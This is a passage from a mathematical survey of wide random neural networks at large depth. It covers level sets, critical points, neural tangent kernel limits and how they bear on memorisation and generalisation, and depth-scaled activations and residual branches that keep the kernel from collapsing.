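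For smooth activations and those with a kink, including the ReLU, the level sets have the ordinary dimension d − 1. Their expected volume is

ω_{d−1} μ^{L/2} e^{−u²/2},

where ω_{d−1} is the volume of S^{d−1}. This is a length if d = 2 and a number of points if d = 1. The zero set of a random linear function on S^2 is one great circle, of length 2π. The zero set of a network is on average μ^{L/2} times as long. For tanh this factor is about 26 at 40 layers, and for the sigmoid it is below 0.0001 at 10 layers. The factor √μ per layer is also the one by which Poole and colleagues found that a layer lengthens a curve of inputs.

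For the ReLU, the expected length of the zero set is 2π at every depth, even though T_L approaches a constant. A deep ReLU network has zeros only if its random constant is close enough to 0 for the ripple to cancel it, which happens with a probability of roughly 1/L. When it does, the zero set has a length of order L. Most deep networks therefore have no zeros, but the few that do have zero sets long enough to keep the average at 2π.

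### Peaks, valleys and saddles

Critical points are the inputs at which the gradient vanishes. Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, computed how many of them to expect for kernels smooth enough to give T_L continuous second derivatives. As depth grows, the expected number of maxima, and likewise of minima or of each type of saddle, behaves as follows:

- for μ < 1 it converges to a positive constant;
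- for μ = 1 it grows like L^{d/2};
- for μ > 1 it grows like μ^{Ld/2}.

A function on S^d that oscillates at frequency k has about k^d peaks. Frequencies are of order √L at criticality and μ^{L/2} in the chaotic phase, so the number of peaks grows like L^{d/2} and μ^{dL/2} respectively. In the ordered phase, the function flattens, which does not remove peaks, and its shape stabilizes.

Di Lillo also counts the critical points above a level u. In the ordered and critical phases, their expected number is asymptotically the expected total times the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u. We would expect this of a nearly constant function, because almost all its critical points lie on the same side of the level.

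The theorem does not cover the ReLU, because the infinite fourth moment of X_L makes the variance of the second derivatives infinite. In simulations of shallow ReLU networks on S^2, the average number of local maxima rose with the resolution of the map, from 3.0 at 768 pixels to 93 at about 3.1 million. Halving the side of a pixel multiplied the count by about 1.8. For tanh, the count stayed near 1.6 at every resolution. Di Lillo conjectures that the infinitely wide ReLU network has infinitely many critical points, possibly forming a set of fractional dimension. A finite ReLU network with one hidden layer has only finitely many isolated peaks, so the count for any fixed network must level off at a fine enough resolution.

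### Fluctuations of averages over the sphere

The fraction of the sphere on which the function exceeds a level differs from one random network to another. In their 2026 paper, Di Lillo and colleagues determine the distribution of such quantities as depth grows. They first subtract from T_L its average over the sphere and rescale the remainder to unit variance. For the resulting function T̂_L they study

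F_L = ∫ w(T̂_L(x)) dx,

where w is a fixed nonlinear function. If w is 1 above the level u and 0 below it, F_L is the volume of the region above u.

In the ordered phase, T̂_L converges to a limiting random function T̂_∞, and F_L converges to the same integral of T̂_∞. Its distribution is typically not Gaussian.

In the critical and chaotic phases there is no such limiting function, and F_L, once centred and divided by its standard deviation, has one of two kinds of limit. The first relevant quantity is the Hermite rank Q, the lowest degree at which the Hermite expansion of w contributes to the fluctuations of F_L. Degree 1 never contributes, because T̂_L averages to zero over the sphere, so Q is at least 2. For the volume above any non-zero level, Q equals 2.

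The second quantity is the singularity exponent α. After centring and magnification, the kernel converges to a function that diverges like θ^{−α} as the angle θ between the inputs shrinks. In the chaotic phase α = 2ν, with ν = −ln G′(ξ)/ln μ as in the rescaled limits. At criticality, α is 2 for smooth activations and 1 for the ReLU. The theorem compares α with d/Q:

- if α ≥ d/Q, the limit is Gaussian;
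- if α < d/Q, it is a non-Gaussian variable built from products of Q Gaussians.

The threshold comes from the variance of the degree-Q part of F_L, which is proportional to the integral of the Q-th power of T̂_L's covariance. With the limiting singularity, the integrand near θ = 0 is of order θ^{−αQ} θ^{d−1}, and its integral is finite exactly when αQ < d. In that case, pairs of inputs a fixed distance apart contribute a share of the variance that does not vanish with depth, so distant parts of the sphere remain dependent and the central limit theorem fails. Otherwise, pairs of very close inputs dominate the variance, and F_L behaves like a sum over many small, nearly independent patches. In the chaotic phase, when α is strictly above the threshold, the variance is of order μ^{−dL/2}, the reciprocal of the number of patches of width μ^{−L/2}.

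The theorem requires G′(ξ) ≠ 0 in the chaotic phase, which excludes centred activations without a linear part. It also requires a regular expansion of G near 1. The expansion as printed omits the factor μ, which would make every network critical. The table applies the threshold to the volume above a non-zero level, for which Q = 2.

| Activation | α | Gaussian limit for |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.88 | d = 1 |
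| ReLU | 1 | d ≤ 2 |
| sin(x) | 1.19 | d ≤ 2 |
| e^{x − 1}, critical | 2 | d ≤ 4 |
| e^{ax − a²}, a² = 2 | 2.60 | d ≤ 5 |

Even where the limit is Gaussian, the bounds on convergence speed are weak. Above the threshold, the Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian is at most of order L^{−d/4} in the chaotic phase and (log L)^{−d/4} at criticality. Most data also have far too many dimensions for the Gaussian case. For 784-pixel images scaled to unit length, d is 783, and a Gaussian limit with Q = 2 would require α ≥ 391.5.

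## What the limits mean for memorisation, training and generalisation

In two settings, a kernel determines what a fully connected network learns. If the hidden weights keep their random values and only a linear output layer trains, the kernel is K_L. If all the weights train and the network is very wide, it is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), defined below. In both cases, take n training inputs with a vector y of labels. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from an output of zero, converges to

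f(x) = k(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ y,

where M is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. A step with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector of M by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ_max, so the slowest direction needs a number of steps of order λ_max/λ_min, the condition number.

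In a deep network, the kernel takes nearly the same value c for every pair of distinct inputs. With its diagonal scaled to 1, M is close to (1 − c)I + c11ᵀ, where 1 is the all-ones vector. This matrix has eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)c along the all-ones vector and 1 − c in every direction whose entries sum to zero.

If c = 0, M is the identity. Gradient descent then fits any labels, all at the same speed, but k(x) is zero for a new input x, so the prediction is zero too. If c is close to 1, the directions that distinguish one label from another have tiny eigenvalues. With n = 1,000 and c = 0.999, the eigenvalues are 0.001 and about 999, and fitting those differences takes around a million steps. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) illustrates both extremes with the Gaussian kernel e^{−|x − x′|²/h}. As L grows, the matrix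 approaches all ones if h = 2^L and the identity if h = 1/L.

### The depth needed to memorise a data set

Liang and Tran-Bach ask how many layers it takes to bring M close to the identity. They define L_κ as the smallest depth at which all eigenvalues of M lie between 1 − κ and 1 + κ, so the condition number is at most (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). They use centred activations because otherwise the correlations do not tend to 0. They also assume |G(ρ)| = G(|ρ|), which holds only for odd or even activations.

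Their first theorem is about n independent random points, uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with (ln n)/d below a constant that depends on φ. If κ is smaller than the largest correlation in the data, then with probability at least 1 − 4/√n

[½ ln((ln n)/d) + ln(1/(2κ))]/ln(a_1^{−2}) ≤ L_κ ≤ [ln((ln n)/d) + 2 ln(3n/κ)]/ln(a_1^{−2}) + 1.

Random points in high dimension are almost orthogonal, and their largest correlation is of order √((ln n)/d). Each layer multiplies these correlations by about a_1², which explains the denominator. A more nonlinear activation has a smaller a_1², so the network needs fewer layers.

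Take 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the sine activation and κ = 0.1. Then a_1² = 0.851 and ln(a_1^{−2}) = 0.161. The lower bound is negative and the upper bound is 98 layers, so the theorem leaves a wide range. A direct estimate is sharper. Liang and Tran-Bach prove that when d is large enough relative to n, the high-degree terms of K_L contribute only a multiple of the identity. For the sine this leaves

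M ≈ (1 − a_1^{2L})I + a_1^{2L} XXᵀ,

where the rows of X are the inputs. When n = d, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ spread over the interval from 0 to 4, by the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. The largest deviation of M from the identity is therefore about 3a_1^{2L}, which falls to 0.1 after about 21 layers. For tanh it takes about 47.

This estimate depends on n and d only through their ratio, so it implies that a fixed depth is enough when n and d grow in proportion. Liang and Tran-Bach write that depth of order log log n is enough in this case, but their printed upper bound gives only order log n. A linear kernel, by contrast, can fit arbitrary labels only if d ≥ n.

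Their second theorem is about densely packed points, with (ln n)/d above a constant. The points fill the sphere as tightly as possible, given a minimum distance between any two of them and between any point and the opposite of another. Here

L_κ ≥ 1.5 (ln n)/(d ln μ) + ln(1/(2κ))/ln(a_1^{−2}) − 1.

Neighbouring points are at a distance of order n^{−1/(d−1)}, so 1 − ρ is of order n^{−2/(d−1)}. Each layer multiplies 1 − ρ by at most μ, and the network has to separate the neighbours before ρ starts to shrink by the factor a_1² per layer. The upper bound has a similar first term, 3(ln n)/((d − 1) ln((μ + 1)/2)), but it also has a term that grows like ln(n/κ) and is not divided by d. The two bounds therefore have the same order only when d is fixed, and the required depth is then of order log n.

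For example, if 1,000 points are spaced evenly over half a circle (d = 2), neighbours are 0.18° apart and their correlation differs from 1 by 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. Iterating the sine's layer map, with μ = 1.313, brings this correlation to 0.54 after 45 layers and below 0.1 after 57. With a million points, getting below 0.1 takes about 108 layers, or 17 more for every tenfold increase in n. Bringing the eigenvalues within 0.1 of 1 takes somewhat longer, because the correlations with many neighbours add up. The theorem's lower bound for 1,000 points is 28 layers.

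### A test with random features

A matrix close to the identity fits any training labels, so we can't infer accuracy on new data from these bounds. Liang and Tran-Bach tested accuracy with the single-layer activation that reproduces K_L. They computed its Hermite coefficients up to degree 20, applied it to 2,048 random projections of each image and trained a logistic regression on the results. The table gives training accuracy, then test accuracy, on CIFAR-10 as fractions.

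| Centred activation | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Mean degree μ⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 21 |
| GELU | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.32 | 9 |
| Swish | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 1.3 |

Depth reduced performance for every activation except the sigmoid, which gained one point. Liang and Tran-Bach attribute this to the sigmoid's slow convergence, which allows a trade-off between memorisation and generalisation. After eight layers, the centred sigmoid still has about 88 per cent of its weight on the linear term, compared with 8 per cent for the centred ReLU. On MNIST, test accuracy stayed between 0.95 and 0.97 for all four activations at depths 1 to 3.

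At depth 8, however, the features approximate the exact kernel poorly. For the ReLU, the mean degree of K_8 (last column of the table) exceeds the cut-off of 20, so the truncated series misses a substantial part of the kernel. M also has rank at most 2,048, the number of features, which is far below the 50,000 training images, so it cannot be close to the identity. The fall in training accuracy points to this problem, because a kernel that memorises better should fit the training set better. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm done by depth from that done by truncation.

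### The neural tangent kernel at large depth

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK in 2018 to describe networks in which every layer trains. It is the inner product of two gradients,

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

taken with respect to all the weights. A small gradient step on the example x′ changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, x′). With each weight written as a standard Gaussian divided by the square root of the previous layer's width, the NTK converges to a fixed function as the width grows and stays constant during training.

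For unit inputs and a normalised activation, the NTK follows the recursion

Θ_L(ρ) = K_L(ρ) + G′(K_{L−1}(ρ)) Θ_{L−1}(ρ), with Θ_0(ρ) = ρ.

The first term comes from the output weights, whose gradient is the last hidden layer. Gradients for earlier weights have to pass back through layer L, which multiplies their inner product by E[φ′(X)φ′(Y)] = G′(K_{L−1}(ρ)). The rest is the NTK of a network with one layer fewer. Unrolling the recursion gives

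Θ_L(ρ) = Σ_{l=0}^{L} K_l(ρ) · G′(K_l(ρ)) G′(K_{l+1}(ρ)) ⋯ G′(K_{L−1}(ρ)).

On the diagonal, K_l = 1 and every factor is μ, so Θ_L(1) = 1 + μ + … + μ^L. Off the diagonal, the behaviour of Θ_L follows from how fast K_l converges.

In the ordered phase, K_l tends to 1, and Θ_L(ρ) and Θ_L(1) both tend to 1/(1 − μ). The gap between them is of order Lμ^L. In the chaotic phase, the diagonal Θ_L(1) grows like μ^L. The factors for distinct inputs tend to G′(ξ), which is below 1, so Θ_L(ρ) tends to ξ/(1 − G′(ξ)).

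At criticality the diagonal Θ_L(1) is L + 1. For a smooth activation, the factor at layer j is about 1 − 2/j, so the product from layer l to layer L is about (l/L)² and the sum Θ_L(ρ) is about L/3. For the ReLU, the factor is about 1 − 3/j, the product is about (l/L)³ and the sum is about L/4. More generally, if a layer maps ε = 1 − ρ to ε − c_1ε^{1+p} + …, the ratio of Θ_L(ρ) to Θ_L(1) tends to p/(2p + 1) as depth grows.

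| Phase | Limit of Θ_L(ρ)/Θ_L(1) | Condition number for n inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1 | grows like nμ^{−L}/L |
| Critical, smooth | 1/3 | tends to 1 + n/2 |
| Critical, ReLU | 1/4 | tends to 1 + n/3 |
| Chaotic | 0 | tends to 1 |

The geometric layer map 1/(2 − ρ) is critical and allows an exact check. For orthogonal inputs, the sum equals L(L + 2)/(3(L + 1)), so the ratio is (1/3)(1 − 1/(L + 1)²).

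Hayou and colleagues proved the limits of 1/3 for tanh and 1/4 for the ReLU, with an error of exact order log(L)/L. Away from the edge of chaos, the values for distinct inputs approach a constant exponentially fast. For residual ReLU networks, the rate is log(L)/L at every weight variance. Hayou and colleagues call the limiting kernel trivial because it has rank one as an operator on functions over the sphere. At criticality, the kernel matrix for a finite data set is still invertible because its values jump from 1/3 to 1 on the diagonal. This jump affects only pairs of identical inputs, so it has no effect on averages over the sphere. A very deep critical network can therefore fit its training set while its predictions elsewhere approach a constant.

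### Conditioning against generalisation

Xiao and colleagues derived the same asymptotics for networks with weight and bias variances, where the map C and its slope χ replace G and μ. They standardise the labels to have mean zero, which removes the constant part of the prediction, and then ask how much of the prediction remains on new inputs.

In the chaotic phase the remainder shrinks like L(C′(ξ)/χ)^L, where C′(ξ) sets how fast the input correlations are lost and χ sets how fast the diagonal grows. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 and σ_w² = 4, the ratio gives a depth scale of 2.3 layers, compared with ℓ_c = 7.0 for the correlations alone. At criticality the remainder shrinks only like 1/L. Xiao and colleagues use this slower decay to explain why critically initialised networks with thousands of layers can still generalise.

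In the ordered phase the prediction keeps a limit that depends on the data. The gap Θ_L(1) − Θ_L(ρ) is, to leading order, a constant times Lμ^L(1 − B(ρ)), where 1 − B is the limiting profile from the branching-process section. Let D be the matrix of profile values between training inputs and δ(x) the corresponding vector for a new input. Inverting M then gives

f(x) → m + δ(x)ᵀ D⁻¹(y − m1), with m = 1ᵀD⁻¹y / 1ᵀD⁻¹1.

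The network fits a constant m to the labels and interpolates the residuals with a kernel that still reflects distances between inputs. The number of training steps needed to reach this solution grows exponentially with depth. For tanh at σ_w² = 1, where χ = 0.76, adding ten layers multiplies the number of steps by up to 15.

Xiao and colleagues tested this trade-off by training convolutional networks without pooling on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, over a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, roughly where −1/ln χ predicts. Schoenholz and colleagues had earlier found that networks far into the chaotic phase failed to train, but they used one learning rate per depth, while Xiao and colleagues scaled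 theirs to 1/λ_max. This difference suggests that step size caused part of the earlier failure.

λ_max determines the largest stable learning rate, which stays constant with depth in the ordered phase, falls like 1/L at criticality and falls exponentially in the chaotic phase. Hayou and colleagues tested the critical case with ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST, and the highest workable rate fell like 1/L, as predicted. They also found a lowest workable rate, which hardly changed with depth, but they could not explain it.

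Xiao and colleagues find that, in the ordered phase, a single dropout layer before the output acts like adding a multiple of the identity to M and keeps the condition number finite. Average pooling worsens conditioning in the ordered and critical phases, multiplying the condition number by the number of positions in the pooling window. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) show in *Order and Chaos* that ordered networks strongly favour constant outputs, which slows training. In image generators, the same tendency contributes to checkerboard patterns and to mode collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same image every time. One of their remedies is to normalise the activation. Subtracting its mean makes any nonlinear activation chaotic at unit variance, so this remedy replaces slow training with a risk of poor generalisation in very deep networks.

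### Three kinds of infinitely deep classifier

A prediction that shrinks to zero is useless for regression, but a classifier uses only its sign. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) study the sign of the NTK predictor for labels ±1 as depth goes to infinity. Their inputs lie on the part of the sphere S^d where all coordinates are non-negative, and the slope μ is finite. A classifier is consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of training examples grows.

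| Activation | Infinitely deep classifier | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| a_0 ≠ 0 | majority vote over all training labels | no |
| a_0 = 0 and a_1 = 0 | label of the nearest training input | no |
| a_0 = 0 and a_1 ≠ 0 | vote with weights of order 1/\|x − x′\|^α | if α = d |

The majority vote arises because every pair of distinct inputs has the same positive kernel value in the limit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for the chaotic and ordered phases, and note that at the edge of chaos it holds for every activation studied so far, including the ReLU. They leave the other critical activations open. Their argument requires a ratio strictly between 0 and 1, and the ratio p/(2p + 1) above meets this condition, so the result should extend to every critical activation with a regular expansion near ρ = 1.

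Radhakrishnan and colleagues' result for the ordered phase differs from the data-dependent limit that Xiao and colleagues found because of the order of limits. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add a small ridge penalty, a multiple of the identity, and remove it only after the depth has gone to infinity. By then the penalty is larger than all the small eigenvalues, so the prediction depends only on the average label.

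At criticality a majority vote is also uninformative when the two classes are equally large, and then the next term in the kernel decides. For the geometric map 1/(2 − ρ), summing the series gives

Θ_L(ρ) = L/3 + 1/(3(1 − ρ)) + (terms that vanish as L grows).

After the common part L/3 cancels, the network weights the training labels in proportion to 1/|x − x′|², apart from a constant offset. A network that the classification lists as a majority vote can therefore still give informative predictions when the data set is balanced.

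The nearest-neighbour rule is easiest to see with the activation (x² − 1)/√2, for which K_L(ρ) = ρ^(2^L). As the depth L grows, the kernel value of the closest training input becomes infinitely larger than all the others. The rule reproduces label noise. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, in both training and test data, it misclassifies about 18 per cent of new examples, compared with 10 per cent for the best classifier.

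For centred activations with a linear part, the weights follow from the earlier limit for fixed inputs. With ξ = 0 and G′(ξ) = a_1², it becomes, for ρ near 1,

K_L(ρ) ≈ constant × a_1^{2L}(1 − ρ)^{−α/2}, with α = −2 ln(a_1²)/ln μ.

The NTK has the same singularity and an extra factor of L + 1. The NTK matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, so the predictor becomes a plain weighted vote. The exponent α is the same as in the fluctuation theorem.

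The case α = d is special because training inputs at every scale of distance from x then contribute equally. The number of inputs between distances r and 2r is proportional to nr^d, and each has weight of order r^{−α}, so their total weight is of order nr^{d−α}. If α > d, the nearest few inputs dominate, and if α < d, the distant ones do. At α = d, each doubling of the distance adds about the same weight. As n grows, more of these groups appear at small distances, so nearby inputs together outweigh distant ones without any single input dominating. The number of groups grows only like log n, which fits the logarithmic convergence rate that Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite.

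They also construct a consistent activation for every d ≥ 2:

φ = 2^{−d/4} h_1 + √(1 − 2^{1−d/2}) h_2 + 2^{−d/4} h_3.

The weights on degrees 1 and 3 are equal, so the mean degree is μ = 2. Since a_1² = 2^{−d/2}, α = d. For d = 2, the quadratic part is zero and the activation is (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12.

This construction would be hard to use. For 784-pixel images, d = 783 and the coefficient of h_1 is about 10⁻⁵⁹, so in ordinary floating-point arithmetic the activation is identical to h_2, and h_2 alone gives the nearest-neighbour rule. Even for d = 2, the kernel value between two distinct inputs after 50 layers is about 10⁻²⁹ times the diagonal value. Random fluctuations in a network of any realistic width would be much larger than that. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether consistency holds at finite width.

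### A critical point that preserves the input correlations

All of these kernels lose the input geometry at leading order, except at the end of the tanh edge, where σ_b = 0 and σ_w = 1/φ′(0). If φ″(0) = 0, the correlation there tends to a limit ρ_∞ that depends on the inputs (see the section on rates). Combette and colleagues show that the infinitely deep NTK is exactly proportional to ρ_∞.

The proportionality comes from two power laws that cancel. At layer l the variance is about 1/(|a|l), with a = φ‴(0)/φ′(0), and the covariance is about ρ_∞/(|a|l). Going back from layer L to layer l, the gradient covariance is multiplied by about 1 − 1/j at each layer j, and so by about l/L in total. The product of the two covariances does not depend on l, so all layers contribute equally. The sum of their contributions tends to ρ_∞/(|a|σ_w²), which is ρ_∞ for the sine and ρ_∞/2 for tanh.

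For the sine with a starting variance of 1, two inputs with correlation 0.5 have an NTK ratio of about 0.41 at infinite depth. Which directions the network learns fast or slowly therefore depends on the data, not the depth. The scale of the inputs also has a large effect. If the inputs are small, ρ_∞ is almost equal to the input correlation and the NTK is almost the linear kernel, which can fit only linear functions. If they are large, ρ_∞ is close to zero over a wide range of input correlations, and the matrix approaches the identity again. For this reason, Combette and colleagues stress input normalisation.

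In their simulations of sine networks with widths of 256 and 512, variances and gradients decay as predicted. With Gaussian weights, this agreement breaks down once the depth is comparable to the width, but random orthogonal weight matrices largely avoid the problem.

### What a fixed kernel leaves out

In all these results the kernel stays fixed at initialisation. Hayou and colleagues compared the resulting predictor with ordinary SGD training of finite networks, both initialised at the edge of chaos. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

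| Depth | tanh, fixed NTK | tanh, SGD | Convolutional ReLU, fixed NTK | Convolutional ReLU, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 60.2 |
| 30 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 75.4 |
| 300 | about 10 | 58.3 | about 10 | 76.3 |

SGD outperforms the kernel predictor at every depth, and for the convolutional network the gap grows from 11 to 27 points between 3 and 30 layers. Hayou and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights probably matter more for generalisation in deep networks than the architecture's built-in bias. The kernel predictor used only 10,000 training images, which may account for part of the gap. The kernel predictor's collapse at 300 layers is sharper than the theory implies. Predictions of order 1/L are small, but scaling every class's score by the same factor does not change which class scores highest, so numerical effects may have contributed to the collapse.

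Xiao and colleagues note that their theory does not apply when a network does not match its NTK, which can happen if the network is too narrow, the learning rate is too large or the parameterisation is different. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the interaction between depth and generalisation is not fully understood even for infinitely wide networks.

In a fully connected network of any depth and with any activation, K_L and the NTK depend only on the angle between inputs, so rotating all the inputs together leaves these kernels unchanged. This symmetry limits what a fixed kernel can learn. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere in 1,000 dimensions and the target is the square of the first coordinate, minus its mean. This target is one of 500,499 independent harmonics of degree 2, which all share the same eigenvalue. The predictor is a combination of n functions,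 one per training example, so by symmetry it captures on average at most n/500,499 of the target's variance, or 2 per cent with 10,000 examples. A network that learns features can escape this bound because its first-layer weights can turn towards the one coordinate that matters.

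## Changing the network with depth so that the kernel does not collapse

The zoomed limits keep the network fixed and move the two inputs closer together as depth grows. The inputs in a data set are fixed, so someone who wants to train a very deep network has to change the layers. If each of L layers gets closer to the identity as L grows, the total change across all the layers can stay fixed, and the kernel still depends on the inputs.

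### From a composed map to a differential equation

Suppose every layer of an L-layer network has the layer map

G(ρ) = ρ + g(ρ)/L.

One layer moves the correlation by g(ρ)/L. This is one step of Euler's method, with step size 1/L, for the differential equation

dρ/dt = g(ρ).

As L grows, the composed kernel K_L(ρ) therefore converges to the solution at time 1 that starts from ρ at time 0.

In terms of Hermite coefficients, the activation puts weight b_k/L on each degree k other than 1 and the rest on its linear part, so

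g(ρ) = Σ_{k≠1} b_k (ρ^k − ρ).

If Σ k b_k is finite, solutions with different starting points never meet, so pairs of inputs with different correlations still have different correlations at infinite depth. The slope of the composed kernel at one tends to e^{g′(1)}, so the network multiplies small squared distances by a fixed factor instead of one that grows or shrinks exponentially with L.

In the branching process, almost every individual now has exactly one child. An individual has k ≠ 1 children with probability b_k/L, and as L grows, the process over L generations approaches a continuous-time branching process with rates b_k.

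The differential equation has the same fixed points as the layer map. Multiplying g by a large constant has the same effect as running the equation for a long time, so the kernel collapses as before. How far the kernel collapses depends on the total nonlinear weight across the layers.

### Leaky ReLU with a slope that depends on depth

The leaky ReLU with negative slope s is φ(x) = sx + (1 − s) max(0, x). For a standard Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, E[X max(0, Y)] = ρ/2 and E[max(0, X) max(0, Y)] = G_ReLU(ρ)/2. Multiplying out gives

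E[φ(X)φ(Y)] = s²ρ + s(1 − s)ρ + (1 − s)² G_ReLU(ρ)/2.

The second moment of φ is (1 + s²)/2. After division by it, the layer map is

G(ρ) = [2sρ + (1 − s)² G_ReLU(ρ)]/(1 + s²).

The two weights add up to 1. With θ = arccos ρ, the ReLU's map is ρ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, and therefore

G(ρ) = ρ + (1 − s)² (sin θ − θ cos θ)/(π(1 + s²)).

Now let s = 1 − c/√L. Then (1 − s)² = c²/L and 1 + s² tends to 2, which leaves

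dρ/dt = (c²/2π)(√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ).

The angle follows dθ/dt = −(c²/2π)(1 − θ cot θ), so for nearby inputs the whole network increases 1/θ by about c²/(6π). The table compares 100 plain ReLU layers with the shaped network for c = 2, which at 100 layers gives the activation a slope of 0.8 for negative inputs.

| Input correlation | ReLU, L = 100 | Shaped, L = 100 | Shaped, L → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
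| −0.5 | 0.996 | 0.314 | 0.226 |
| 0 | 0.996 | 0.477 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.688 | 0.662 |
| 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.917 |

The values converge slowly to those in the last column, because 1 + s² approaches 2 only at rate 1/√L. For orthogonal inputs, the correlation is still 0.426 at 10,000 layers.

Only the exponent 1/2 gives a limit in which the kernel neither collapses nor stays linear. With s = 1 − c/L^p, the sum of the L steps is proportional to c²L^{1−2p}. As L grows, this sum diverges for p < 1/2 and all correlations go to 1, while for p > 1/2 it vanishes and the kernel stays linear. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, prove the same three cases for networks whose depth is proportional to their width, where the equation also has random terms.

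### Smooth activations have a common limit

For a smooth activation with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1, Li and colleagues zoom in on the origin by using sφ(x/s), where s now stands for a scale that grows with the size of the network. Take s = a√L. A Taylor expansion gives

sφ(x/s) = x + φ″(0)x²/(2s) + φ‴(0)x³/(6s²) + ….

The quadratic term contributes weight φ″(0)²/(4s²) on degree 0 and φ″(0)²/(2s²) on degree 2. The cubic term adds only weights of order 1/s⁴ beyond the linear part, which are negligible over L layers. If normalisation keeps the variance at 1, the limit is

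dρ/dt = β(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ), with β = φ″(0)²/(4a²).

The same factor (1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ) appeared in Combette and colleagues' recursion at the end of the critical curve. Here the equation can be solved explicitly, because (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ) decays like e^{−βt}. All activations with φ″(0) ≠ 0 therefore lead to one family of kernels with a single parameter, β. At β = 1, orthogonal inputs end at correlation 0.387.

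Tanh and sine have φ″(0) = 0, so this scaling leaves their kernel linear. To get a nonlinear kernel, they need the slower scale s = aL^{1/4}, at which the cubic term remains in the limit and gives dρ/dt = −(φ‴(0)²/(6a⁴))(ρ − ρ³).

### Residual branches

A residual network reaches the same limits without changing the activation. Let r now be the share of the variance that the skip connection carries (written r² earlier), so the layer map is G_res(ρ) = (1 − r)G(ρ) + rρ. A fixed r only slows the collapse. If 1 − r = v/L, the composed kernel converges to the solution of dρ/dt = v(G(ρ) − ρ) and never collapses.

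The leaky ReLU's layer map already has this form, with r = 2s/(1 + s²). Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) prove the equivalence in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, though the statement of their proposition omits the factor 2 that appears in the proof.

Hayou (2024), in *Commutative Scaling of Width and Depth in Deep Neural Networks*, studies residual ReLU networks in which layer l adds α_l times a random branch to its input. The variance stays bounded with depth if and only if Σα_l² does. With α_l = L^{−γ}, this requires γ ≥ 1/2. Any γ above 1/2 leaves the input kernel unchanged in the limit, while γ = 1/2 gives

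dρ/dt = ½(G_ReLU(ρ) − ρ),

the leaky-ReLU equation with c = 1. Infinitely many layers then take a correlation of 0 to only 0.141 and one of 0.5 to 0.550. The scales need not be equal. If Σα_l² = 1 and no single layer dominates, the running sum of the α_l² plays the role of time, so the final kernel is the same. Hayou notes that the initialisation of GPT-2, an early large language model, used the factor L^{−1/2}.

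Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, had earlier analysed residual networks whose weight variances do not depend on depth. They found that correlations still converge to a constant, but usually at a polynomial rate. For tanh, the reason is that every layer adds roughly the same variance to the skip path. Layer l then supplies a share of about 1/l, and the effective time after L layers is ln L. As the variance grows, tanh saturates and acts like the sign function, whose layer map (2/π) arcsin ρ has slope 2/π at zero. If the residual branches add no bias to the skip path, the correlation decays like

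e^{−(1 − 2/π) ln L} = L^{−0.36},

so it falls only about fivefold between layers 10 and 1,000. For the ReLU, the variance on the skip path grows exponentially and every layer keeps a constant share, which gives the 1/L² rate described earlier. In their experiments on MNIST, the largest weight variance at which tanh networks still did best fell roughly like 1/L, so a good initialisation has to take the depth into account.

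Normalising the input of each branch, as many Transformers do, also makes the effective depth of a ReLU network grow logarithmically with the number of layers. If each branch adds variance 1 to a skip path that starts with variance 1, then after l layers the next layer changes the correlation ρ by (G(ρ) − ρ)/(l + 2). Orthogonal inputs reach a correlation of only 0.76 after 1,000 such layers, and 1 − ρ eventually falls like 1/(ln L)².

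### Deep Kernel Shaping

A nearly linear kernel is easy to obtain, since a linear network has one. But gradient descent must then move the weights a long way before the network does anything nonlinear. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, developed a method, Deep Kernel Shaping, that sets the amount of nonlinearity directly. It imposes four conditions on the network at initialisation:

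- An input variance of 1 leads to an output variance of 1.
- The slope of the variance map at 1 is 1, so errors in the variance neither grow nor shrink.
- Orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal.
- The slope of the composed correlation map at one is at most ζ, a constant somewhat above 1, and individual layers are as nonlinear as this limit allows.

The last two conditions keep the whole kernel close to the identity. If c_k are the power-series weights of K_L, then c_0 = 0 and Σ(k − 1)c_k ≤ ζ − 1. The weights on degrees 2 and above therefore sum to at most ζ − 1, so |K_L(ρ) − ρ| ≤ 2(ζ − 1) for every ρ.

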